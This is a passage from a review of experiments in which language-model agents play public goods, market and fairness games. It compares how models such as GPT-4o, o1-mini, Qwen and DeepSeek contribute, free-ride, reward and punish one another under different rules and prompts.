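Without punishment, agents would earn an average of 40 + 0.6 × their average contribution, because rewards only move tokens between agents. GPT-4o earned 48.1, almost exactly the 48.2 this formula gives. o3-mini at high effort earned only 37.0, compared with the formula's 47.5 and the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. It was the one model that punished nearly as often as it rewarded, and as in many groups of people, its punishment cost more than the extra contributions brought in.

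### Reasons for free-riding

The agents had to explain each decision, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 categories. They then compared the four models without reasoning training, which became more cooperative over time, with o1-mini, which became less cooperative.

| Reason given when deciding how much to contribute | More cooperative models | o1-mini |
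|---|---|---|
| To encourage cooperation | 92% | 28% |
| To follow the game's equilibrium | 4% | 36% |
| To benefit from others' contributions without matching them | 0.1% | 28% |

In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But agents choose their own group, and o1-mini usually avoided the one with sanctions. Its most common reasons included avoiding risk (37%) and complexity (27%), reasons the cooperative models rarely gave.

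The cooperative models were not necessarily more generous, since 84% of their explanations for contributing also mentioned increasing their own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrote that contributing everything would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own. In a group of seven, this is false for a single round, because an agent gets back only 0.23 for each token it contributes. Some of Llama's cooperation may therefore come from a mistake about the payoffs, although its claim could still be true overall if the other agents reward Llama for contributing, which it also mentioned.

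Of these models' explanations for their rewards and punishments, 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. This may be one reason they preferred rewards, even though the new labels each round made it impossible to single out a past punisher. All of this evidence depends on the models' explanations, which may not describe what produced their decisions. The explanations were also sorted by one of the models in the experiment.

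The researchers also varied the game for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run per version. Llama always contributed at least 86% of its tokens, even when a punishment took only 1 token from its target instead of 3, so the threat of punishment probably didn't explain its cooperation. Contributions by o1-mini ranged from 7% to 50% and were lowest with a multiplier of 2.5, which should have made contributing more attractive. Describing the game as a community project reduced o1-mini's free-riding from 69% to 46%, but it still cooperated much less than Llama.

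### Adding punishment to the standard game

The 2025 experiment does not show whether the power to punish raised contributions, because agents could always join a group with sanctions. Teo tested this in June 2026 with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Teo argues that each model stays at one level instead of adjusting as the game goes on.

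Teo used the game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in sixteen cities, in which groups of four play ten rounds, and ran 24 groups for each combination of settings. Punishment raised people's average contribution in the final round from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens out of 20, but it slightly lowered contributions among models of every size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Range under four names for the sanction | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
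|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | – | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 9.3–11.1 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | – | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 12.6–16.0 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 5.9–10.7 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5–8.0 | −0.25 |

Part of the contrast arises because people and models behave differently without punishment. People's contributions fall over ten rounds, so punishment can help by preventing the decline. The models' contributions tended to rise slightly from round to round, and a group that already contributes 15.6 tokens cannot gain another 12.

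Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones, which is called antisocial punishment. The largest model punished low contributors more. Revenge does not seem to explain the antisocial pattern, because the correlation between being punished in one round and punishing in the next was close to zero at every model size (between −0.13 and 0.12). Teo suggests that these models react to whoever stands out, since they already showed the antisocial pattern in the first round. The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters did show it then, but the one with 7 billion initially punished low contributors more.

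The prompts make it hard to draw conclusions about deterrence or revenge. The prompts for the contribution decision, which Teo prints in full, leave out the fact that others can punish, so an agent could not contribute more to avoid a fine before it had experienced one. The prompt for the punishment decision lists the current round's contributions but not earlier fines. An agent can hardly retaliate for a fine it isn't told about, so the near-zero correlation may reflect the prompt more than the models.

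Teo also described the same sanction as a "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points" to see whether a harsh word discouraged contributions. It did not consistently do so, and "punishment" produced the highest contributions at three of the four model sizes. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not its name, lowered cooperation. However, changing the name often made more difference than adding punishment did. Agents with 14 billion parameters contributed 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment". Agents with 7 billion contributed 16.0 when it was called a "fee", slightly more than without any sanction.

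Teo also cautions that the antisocial pattern needs replication, because the wording as well as model size affected which contributors the models punished, and that the true amount of punishment may be higher than reported, because the program recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer.

### Sanctions in a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (July 2026), Ng and Shen made punishment voluntary in a trading game. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods but benefited only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to maximise their own utility, with no obligation to cooperate.

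The researchers tried eight sets of rules, each in a single run of 200 rounds. After round 50 they added agents that always cheat, eventually 16 of them. Under one set of rules, an agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from any other agent. Honest agents did worst under these rules, accumulating an average of 685 units, compared with 1,209 when agents could only talk. They did best, averaging 1,556, with a mediator that could carry out both sides of a trade so that neither agent could cheat.

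Agents that could punish earned 43% less than agents that could only talk. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, but if agents had just ignored the option to punish, they should have earned about as much as the agents that could only talk. The gap was already there in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, when honest agents earned 189 units if they could punish and 318 if they could only talk.

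If punishment caused this whole early loss, each agent must have spent an average of about 0.65 units per round on it, since every unit spent destroys 4 in total. Agents would then have been punishing too much rather than too little. They might also have traded less because they feared sanctions, or the run might have been unusually bad. Ng and Shen do not report how many sanctions agents imposed, so any of these explanations could be right.

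### When only a manager can punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026), five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. One of them, the manager, can spend tokens to punish or reward the others at three times the cost. The other four cannot punish, so this is not peer punishment, but the experiment does show how language models respond to the possibility of a fine.

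The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus in June 2026, running each setup two to five times. They counted any contribution above zero as cooperation. Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time on their own and 100% of the time under a manager, which the researchers attribute to enforcement. But agents with a manager could also talk to one another, and talking alone raised Grok 3's rate to 95%. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to 62% with talking alone, and was 56% to 76% with both talking and a manager.

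Groups that mixed five of the six models give better evidence, because they could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, all of these groups cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the groups that included Qwen, but by only half a point in the group without Qwen.

A manager may not have to punish workers to get them to cooperate. In six pairings, the researchers put a manager from one model family in charge of four workers from another. The managers never punished or rewarded anyone, yet Qwen workers cooperated 91% to 95% of the time. The threat of punishment may have been enough, because the workers could read the rules. But the Qwen workers also had a more cooperative model in their group, which could have influenced them without any threat.

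### Judging other people's bargains

Models seem more likely to punish when they judge a single unfair act. *Outraged AI* (2025) adapts a classic game in which an observer sees one player divide money with another and can pay to punish the divider. People and language models each made 60 such decisions, in which punishing cost 0 to 9 points. *Outraged AI* (2025) also recorded self-reported emotions and concludes that the models put emotion ahead of cost when enforcing fairness.

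*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a similar task with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The observer received $10 for accepting another player's division of $30 and had to give up money to reject it. Several models rejected unfair divisions at rates the paper describes as close to people's.

In both experiments the other players were simulated, so punishment could not change anyone's later behaviour. The observer also only had to respond to an obvious injustice, and did not have to decide how much to contribute or risk being punished in return. An agent that passes this test may still prefer rewards to punishment, or do nothing, in a repeated game with several other agents.

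### Model, prompt or game?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the model matters. They kept the game and prompt the same, yet average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens across models. Some behaviors also appear in more than one experiment. GPT-4o almost never punished in their game, and Seyedin and colleagues found that it rarely used its powers as a manager.

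DeepSeek-V3's results are harder to interpret. The model cooperated well in 2025 when the prompt gave it no goal, and did badly with sanctions in Ng and Shen's market, where the prompt told it to care only about itself. But the barter market with cheats is also a very different game, and the researchers accessed the model through different services more than a year apart. Separating the effect of the prompt from that of the game would require running both prompts in both games.

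Bin Tareaf (August 2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the effect of the prompt more systematically. He ran twelve open-weight models through five games, including a public goods game with punishment, and changed one feature at a time. Changes to the content, such as telling agents to be selfish or describing a choice in moral terms, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes only to how the same information was presented altered it in 8 of 71. In one of those 8, reversing the order of two listed actions reduced a model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

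Most of the models contributed about as much as people did in the first round, but none matched people's contributions at the end of the game. Measuring only the first round could therefore make the models seem more human than they are.

Bin Tareaf also used the ultimatum game to check whether models were repeating published results. One player offers to share 100 points, and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. People often punish low offers this way. In an altered version, a player who rejects an offer gets 40 points, so an agent that wants more points should reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models used 40 points as its cutoff, and it was the only reasoning model in the set. Reasoning may make a model more responsive to the payoffs of the game it is playing, which would lead it to free-ride when it doesn't expect a fine and to contribute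 when it does.

Chance is another possible explanation for differences between experiments. Seyedin and colleagues twice tested groups that had no manager and could not communicate. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one set of runs and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek V3 cooperated 64% and 97% of the time. The paper describes the two conditions identically, so a difference of 30 or 40 points between single experiments may not be due to punishment.

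### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Guo and colleagues did test Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in their harvesting game. The agents could freeze one another but still exhausted the apples. That game has no explicit fee or fine, so it is hard to compare with the public goods experiments.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work on tasks in groups of up to nine copies. Training reinforces every copy according to the group's result. Unlike the other language-model agents, these copies change their weights in response to reward.

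In the researchers' collective-action experiments, training on a shared reward did not improve cooperation uniformly. How much the agents cooperated varied with the incentives in each situation and with enforcement. But a response to enforcement does not show that the agents would give up some of their own reward to punish one another.
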